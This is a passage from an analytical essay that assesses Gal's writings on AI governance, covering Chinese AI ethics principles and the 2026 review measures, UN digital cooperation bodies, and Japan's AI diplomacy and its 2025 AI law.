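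The MERICS report shows why one sentence is too little. Several Chinese video-surveillance projects required the ability to detect Uighurs, and Alibaba developed software that could do this. MERICS argues that this goes well beyond algorithmic bias because the government is using AI against particular ethnic groups. Gal cites press articles on subjects like stadium surveillance and racist software to show that other countries do something similar. Those are real problems, but software that accidentally misreads some faces differs from software that a state orders to pick out a minority.

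MERICS also finds a wide gap between principle and practice, which it considers particularly pronounced in China but not unique to it. The facial recognition company Megvii is an example. One of its executives sat on the expert committee behind the Governance Principles, and the company was among those associated with software for tracking minorities. Megvii also set up its own AI ethics committee, but one of the listed members says he never joined. Gal partly answers this criticism in her essay, where she wrote that the Joint Pledge was a draft that might not materialise and that harmony had not yet moved beyond discussion.

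Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, argue most directly that similar words can hide different values. They compare the eight Governance Principles with the requirements of the EU's expert group on AI. On fairness, the European text protects members of particular groups, such as those defined by gender, ethnicity or disability, while the Chinese text aims to upgrade all industries and reduce disparities between regions. The EU text says that AI must be fair, and the Chinese text says that it should eliminate prejudice "as much as possible". On privacy, the European text protects people from companies and the state, but the Chinese text protects them only from companies and malicious actors.

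Gal had made this last point herself, but it weakens her thesis more than she acknowledges. If a Chinese and a European official both promise to respect privacy, but only the European promise binds the police, they have agreed on rather little. Gal still concludes that "we're all in the same boat, using very similar oars". Fung and Etienne reach a surprisingly similar conclusion. They call the two sets of guidelines complementary and want both adopted together, which is hard to reconcile with the difference they found over the state.

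Their explanation is also weaker than their comparison. They trace the state's access to data to a Confucian habit of trusting the heads of family and state, and say that Chinese citizens readily accept it. But they also say that Japan has a similar Buddhist and Confucian culture and low trust in its government. Chinese people also care about privacy. MERICS cites a 2019 survey in which over 70% of respondents worried about privacy violations from facial recognition, and a visitor successfully sued a Hangzhou wildlife park for requiring it at the gate. These examples are better evidence of attitudes toward companies than toward the police, though suing the police would also be much riskier. Creemers's explanation, that the Party puts its own security first, doesn't depend on assumptions about national character.

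The law has changed a little since Gal wrote. In August 2021, China adopted a Personal Information Protection Law, which also applies to state bodies. From the draft, MERICS expected the law to have little effect on surveillance, because officials can always invoke national security or the public interest.

Harmony is open to the same dispute. For Zeng it means people and machines evolving together. Creemers traces it to an imperial doctrine in which everyone learned their place and did its duties. MERICS suggests that "human-machine harmony" may be meant to prepare society for more monitoring, but the evidence is thin because it depends on reading the phrase alongside a call for "public opinion guidance" in a different document. Still, Gal does not consider any political reading of harmony, and this is a real omission because China's leaders have long used the word as a slogan.

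### From Article 10 to ethics committees

Gal expected China to make further progress "from principles to action", and it has, in much the form suggested in Article 10. The forecast was fairly safe, because China had already promised in its 2017 plan to have an initial system of AI laws and ethical norms by 2025.

In 2023, China introduced ethics reviews for science and technology in general. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published the rules in English as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*. On 20 March 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which had backed the Joint Pledge, issued trial measures for AI with nine other departments. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported them on 3 April.

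Under the official Chinese text, universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies are responsible for reviewing their own AI work. They must set up ethics committees that include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. An organisation without a capable committee can use an outside service centre.

Suppose a company wants to develop software that adjusts insulin doses without a doctor. It gives its committee details of the algorithms, data sources and intended users, along with a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five members meet to consider human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, traceable responsibility and privacy. They normally have 30 days to approve the project, reject it, or send it back for revision and another review. Because the software makes highly autonomous decisions that affect health, outside experts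 must also check the committee's opinion within another 30 days. After approval, the committee generally reviews the project at least every six months and can stop it.

Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), an unofficial English translation, is mostly reliable, but its introduction overstates the rules. For instance, it says companies must submit proof of an ethics review when they file an algorithm with the authorities, but no article requires this.

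The measures fill some of the gaps that MERICS found in 2021. It reported that ethics committees in healthcare did not cover the technology firms that built most medical AI, and that in several provinces the committees lacked technical expertise. The new rules cover companies and require that expertise. They are a real step beyond a list of values, and Gal deserves credit for singling out Article 10 when it was one clause in a draft pledge.

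Harmony has had less influence, and Gal's remark that it had yet to play a practical role still holds. In 2021 the national *Ethical Norms for New Generation AI* still called for harmony between people and machines, but also required that AI always stay under human control. The 2026 measures mention harmony once, in a list of aims for innovation in article 1. It is not among the six things a committee considers, which include whether users can control the system and intervene in it.

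The committees also have limited independence. They are supposed to work independently, but they sit inside the organisations they review. Outside experts are required for only three kinds of system:

- systems that combine human and machine and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- systems that can mobilise society or steer public opinion
- highly autonomous systems where safety or health is at risk

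Article 26 lets projects skip the expert check if they already need registration or approval under China's rules on generative AI, recommendation algorithms or synthetic media, and if those rules cover ethics. This probably exempts many of the chatbots and news feeds most able to influence opinion.

Of Gal's four cases, an autonomous diagnostic system would need the expert check, and software that reads pupils' faces might. A sentencing tool or a social credit score does not clearly fall into any of the list's three categories. The measures give developers a right to appeal against a committee's decision, but give no such right to the people whom a system scores or sentences. They also do not require committees to publish their decisions.

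The measures also do little to limit the state's own use of AI. They regulate research and development, so a company that builds a camera system for the police may need a review, but they don't name the police force that uses it among the responsible bodies. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the 2025 draft, comes with a note that the reviews are meant to confirm that AI does not endanger lives or undermine the "Party-led social order". The final text never mentions the Party, but it does list public order among the things AI might put at risk. A committee that takes this risk seriously is more likely to object to an app for organising protests than to police cameras that film protesters.

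In May 2026 the ministry launched a pilot programme to work out how to apply the measures, starting in provinces that host national AI pilot zones. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) gives algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as examples of the risks that prompted it.

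## The United Nations and Japan's diplomacy, 2020 to 2021

Gal advised the United Nations on AI in 2020. Her Nesta essay had ended with a call for cooperation that included China, and at the UN she tried to organise cooperation on that scale. Around the New Year, as she was leaving, she wrote an essay on Japan's AI diplomacy. Japan was a test case for such cooperation because it helps write the common rules but uses AI at home in ways that make some of its partners uneasy.

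### What Gal did at the UN

Gal's biographies give her two different titles. The author note to the Nesta essay lists her as technology adviser to the Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. Ema and colleagues call her technology adviser and AI lead in the office that handled the UN's 75th anniversary and the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, the Secretary-General's 2020 plan for international work on digital technology.

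The Panel and Roadmap jobs were probably the same. Secretary-General António Guterres convened the Panel in July 2018, and it reported in June 2019, almost a year before the first dated evidence of Gal at the UN. According to the United Nations' *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, the office of Under-Secretary-General Fabrizio Hochschild then coordinated the follow-up. Ema places Gal in that office. Eight virtual roundtables, one of them on AI, discussed the Panel's recommendations, and their advice fed into the Roadmap. An adviser on the Panel's follow-up would therefore have worked on the Roadmap as part of the same job.

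No source credits her with writing any of the Roadmap, though she may have contributed to the AI paragraphs. The Carnegie Council biography describes her as leading AI work in the Roadmap's implementation, which is a different task from drafting. She also belonged to an OECD expert group on AI risk and accountability, so she had first-hand knowledge of one of the existing forums.

### The Roadmap's plan for AI

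The Roadmap (United Nations, 2020) is dated 29 May, and Guterres presented it on 11 June. Only a handful of its 96 paragraphs deal with AI. Many of the others are about more basic problems, such as the 3.6 billion people who had no internet access.

Guterres counted more than 160 sets of AI ethics and governance principles around the world, with no common platform to bring them together. Developing countries were absent from most prominent AI forums or had little voice in them. Countries outside the existing groups, and some of the UN's own agencies, could not easily follow what those groups were doing. Many governments also needed more expertise to oversee AI in public services.

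He proposed a multi-stakeholder advisory body made up of member states, UN entities, companies, universities and civil society groups. It would offer guidance, share good practice and exchange views on standards and compliance, while "taking into account existing mandates and institutions". It would have no power to make rules. The body would add to 160 uncoordinated efforts, but nearly every country already belongs to the UN, whereas the other forums had chosen their members.

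Guterres was firmer about human rights, and the limits he proposed do not depend on a country's culture. He wrote that technologies such as facial recognition must not erode rights or worsen discrimination, and he wanted legal protection against surveillance by states as well as companies. He also repeated his call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

### Japan abroad and at home

Gal's essay, *Japan's Role in Multilateralism on AI Governance*, appeared in the 2021 collection by Ema and colleagues. She writes that Japan had joined almost every AI forum open to it. Japan took part in the OECD's work on its AI recommendations of May 2019, which became the basis for principles that the G20 adopted the next month at a meeting Japan hosted in Tsukuba.

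Japan sat on the steering committee of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments and experts launched in June 2020, and co-chaired its working group on the future of work. Japan was an observer on the Council of Europe committee that was considering an AI treaty, and it paid for one of the committee's publications. In 2020 it issued joint statements on technology with the United States, the European Union and India.

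Gal's account of AI in Japan mostly follows her Handbook chapter, but she adds an economic motive. Japan's population fell by 0.22% in the year to October 2019, its ninth annual fall in a row, so it had an obvious use for machines that could do the work. But it produced about 2% of the world's AI research papers, and Gal thought it would have to develop software faster to benefit from its own demand.

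Gal sees a tension between Japanese officials, who promote "human-centric" AI abroad and warn against over-reliance on it, and some citizens, who try to marry a hologram. Ema agrees in her commentary on the essay that there is a gap. She writes that the government and small groups of experts decide on values from the top down and then present them abroad, while Japanese companies show very little sensitivity to fairness, accountability and transparency. She adds that the idea of humans and artifacts living together is "extremely alarming" to the international community, especially in the West.

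However, Gal cites no clause in the OECD or G20 principles that a robot funeral or a hologram wife would violate. Under those principles, AI should be fair, transparent, safe and accountable, and a person can love a hologram that is fully transparent. The warning against over-reliance that she cites comes from Japan's own Cabinet Office, so the conflict is at least partly between Japanese officials and Japanese consumers.

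She also calls Japan "a uniquely AI-embracing society", which is too broad. Her evidence is mostly about robots and fictional characters, and people can apparently be fond of robots but slow to try generative AI. In a Japanese government survey published in 2025, about 27% of respondents in Japan had used generative AI, compared with about 69% in the United States and 81% in China.

### The Galápagos Syndrome and over-alignment

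Gal uses the history of mobile phones to show what could happen if Japan paid too little attention to the rest of the world. In her account, Japan rushed to build its own 3G network, then found that other countries had agreed on a different standard. Japanese phones could not be sold abroad, and foreign phones had compatibility problems in Japan. The Japanese called this the Galápagos Syndrome, after the islands whose species evolved in isolation.

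Gal's history is slightly off. The home-grown standard that other countries rejected was Japan's second-generation one, from the 1990s. Japan's problem with 3G was mostly that it launched early, in 2001, and for years many foreign networks could not support what its phones did. A country can therefore isolate itself by moving early as well as by choosing a different standard, which makes the lesson broader.

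The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a phone built for the wrong network is useless abroad, while a companion that breaks a foreign rule may only need new software. If a Tokyo company wanted to sell its hologram wife in Shanghai, a programmer could comply with China's 2026 rules by adding the two-hourly time reminders only to the Chinese version. The comparison works better for physical safety standards, because a delivery robot with the wrong brakes needs new hardware.

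Gal thought that Japan had learned its lesson with AI, though not with robotics. She also worried that it might make the opposite mistake and over-align with a mostly Western consensus, which could marginalise its own traditions and lose much of what Society 5.0 was meant to achieve. She saw a possible clash if other countries made Japan's international standing conditional on changes to its domestic market. For example, if the G7 agreed that no AI should ever count as a member of society, Japan would have to disown a chatbot that already has residency in Tokyo.

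The consensus is less foreign to Japan than this worry implies. Japanese officials had been promoting international AI principles since 2016, and in 2017 they drafted nine for discussion in the G7 and the OECD. The principles that the OECD adopted in 2019 are fairly similar to Japan's. A country is less likely to find rules stifling if it helped to write them, although the Japanese officials may not have consulted many shrine priests or robot makers.

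Gal concludes that Japan can, for now, balance its own approach at home with a mostly Western one abroad, because the two are not mutually exclusive. Japanese diplomats emphasise "trustworthy" AI, a term broad enough to cover technical, ethical and social measures without ruling out anything that people in Japan do with their robots. She thinks the balance could fail if the Japanese became more worried about dependence on robots and romantic attachment to them, or if foreign criticism of Japanese designs grew. This forecast is cautious and hard to refute. She writes that Japan's balancing act will be an important model to study even if it falters.

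### Who should be in the room?

In March 2021 Gal spoke more generally about inclusion at an online congress, transcribed in the Carnegie Council's *ICGAI Catalyzing Cooperation* (2021). She complained mainly that governments that already agree with one another write the rules before inviting others to sign. She warned that countries from the Global South may then arrive to find "walled regulatory gardens". She took the image from internet access in developing countries, where some companies had offered a few selected sites instead of the open web.

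GPAI was a good example of what Gal meant. It started with 15 countries and had added four by the end of 2020. Raja Chatila, who co-chaired one of its working groups, told the same audience that members had to accept the OECD principles. Gal nevertheless praised GPAI for taking steps towards inclusion. Japan, her model of successful balancing, had helped to set up GPAI.

Gal wanted these initiatives to include different societies, cultures, beliefs and values, and above all the people who most depend on access to them. She had asked the same of China's AI ethics bodies in her Nesta essay. She did not think taking part should require agreement in advance, and said it would be "unreasonable and risky" to treat Western norms as the international standard. She instead proposed a decentralised arrangement of many initiatives that coexist, cooperate and give one another's approaches equal consideration.

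Gal is least convincing when she calls it a misconception that more participants make consensus harder and governance less effective. In the Ema collection, a frustrated Japanese bureaucrat describes chaotic meetings of very different people, with no direction or agenda. In the Carnegie Council's *Technology Governance and the Role of Multilateralism, with Amandeep Singh Gill*, Gill, who became the UN's technology envoy in 2022, was asked why the organisation moves so slowly on technology. He replied that the equality of states gives every country a say but comes with a trade-off. Gal would have done better to accept the delay and argue that it is worthwhile, because a quick agreement among nineteen countries is not global.

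She also wanted international rules to be flexible enough for many different values without being too vague, but did not explain how. Narrow rules may be the best way to do this. For example, requiring machines to disclose that they are machines is precise and still lets people in Japan hold funerals for robot dogs. A rule that AI must respect human dignity sounds stronger but would resolve fewer disputes, because one official could use it to ban Gatebox and another to defend it.

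### The case for common rules

Other speakers at the congress wanted more uniformity. Doris Leuthard, a former Swiss president who had served on the High-level Panel, argued that divergent approaches lead to competing standards, reduce trust and discourage cooperation. She pointed out that food, medicines and cars could be sold around the world only because common standards had made people trust them. She hoped for globally agreed norms and eventually a UN charter. Wendell Wallach, the congress's lead organiser, called the "patchwork quilt" of principles and policies inadequate. He feared that distributed governance could become a cacophony, even on issues where agreement is essential.

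Leuthard and Wallach were worried about weak rules. Neither argued that respect for cultural difference shelters abuses, but their worry leads easily to that argument. Xue Lan, who chaired the committee behind China's 2019 Governance Principles, also spoke at the event. He asked for "common values while respecting differences" and for respect for each country's laws. His position sounds much like Gal's, but it could also be used to defend the surveillance of Uighurs, which the Chinese authorities consider lawful.

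Gal's talk gives no way to tell the two kinds of difference apart, and it doesn't mention human rights. The Roadmap was better on this, since Guterres combined a call for wider participation with limits that apply to everyone. It also helps to ask who bears the burden of a local practice and whether they can refuse it. A man chooses to buy a hologram wife and can switch it off, while a Uighur in front of a police camera has no such choice. These two cases are easy to separate, but those in between, such as companions for children, are harder.

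### The UN bodies that followed

The UN took more than three years to set up the advisory body, forming the 39-member High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. Its members included Mira Murati of OpenAI and the Chinese legal scholar Zhang Linghan, according to TIME's *Amandeep Singh Gill*. Arisa Ema and Zeng Yi, whom Gal had drawn on in her writing, were also members.

The body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. Its findings showed that Gal's warning about walled gardens had been accurate. Its members looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries took part in none of them, while only the seven G7 members, including Japan, took part in all of them.

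Days later, the UN's member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, which called for a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *News and Resources*, the General Assembly appointed 40 experts to the panel for three years in February 2026. They chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The panel's first full report is due in 2027. The Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

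Guterres had proposed one body to both advise and bring people together. The UN now has experts who assess the evidence and a separate forum where every government can speak, but neither can make binding rules. Rahimi-Midani (2025) had already complained in *Global Goals, Local Realities* that the Compact gave no concrete guidance for either.

Much of the old problem remains. In February 2026, Gill admitted that having so many conversations about AI at once means fragmentation, Cheney (2026) reports in *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector*. At about the same time, Claire Melamed of the United Nations Foundation said that over 100 countries were still outside forums such as the G7 and G20, according to Devex's *Mind the AI gap*. Gal had wanted many initiatives that cooperate, and many now exist, but their cooperation is patchy.

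### Japan from Hiroshima to the 2025 law

Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process during its G7 presidency in 2023. That October, the G7 agreed on guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI. The code's eleven points include testing systems for risks, reporting publicly on what they can and cannot do, and helping users identify AI-generated content. According to the Atlantic Council's *AI Connect II webinar*, one Japanese official played a crucial role in both this process and the earlier OECD principles, so Japan's diplomacy had some continuity of staff as well as policy.

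The Hiroshima AI Process supports Gal's view of Japan as a leader in AI diplomacy, but it also followed the sequence she had criticised. The G7 wrote the rules first, and then in 2024 Japan started a Friends Group for other countries that supported them. None of the code's eleven points concerns people's attachment to machines, so Japan could lead the process without changing its approach to machine companions at home. The balance between its diplomacy and its domestic approach lasted partly because no one challenged it.

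Japan also signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty in February 2025. The treaty lets each country choose how to apply its obligations to private companies, which is the sort of flexibility Gal wanted. It also lets governments exempt national security activities, which excludes much of the surveillance that a common rule might have restrained.

In May 2025 Japan's parliament passed its first general AI law, which came fully into force in September. The law is mainly meant to promote AI research and use. It created a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and requires the government to prepare guidelines in keeping with international norms. Officials can look into cases where AI has infringed people's rights and advise the companies involved, but the law sets no fines for companies that ignore the advice.

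Gal had expected Japan to take a distinctly Japanese approach at home while aligning with other countries abroad, and the law fits this fairly well. Its reference to international norms also suggests that Japan does not want to repeat its experience with phones. But the motive was largely economic and had little to do with religious tradition or the idea of robots as friends. The government thought that Japan was falling behind in AI investment and use.

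The clash with the West over Japan's companion products does not seem to have happened. China has the most detailed national rules on these products, and Japan's new law has no specific provisions on them.
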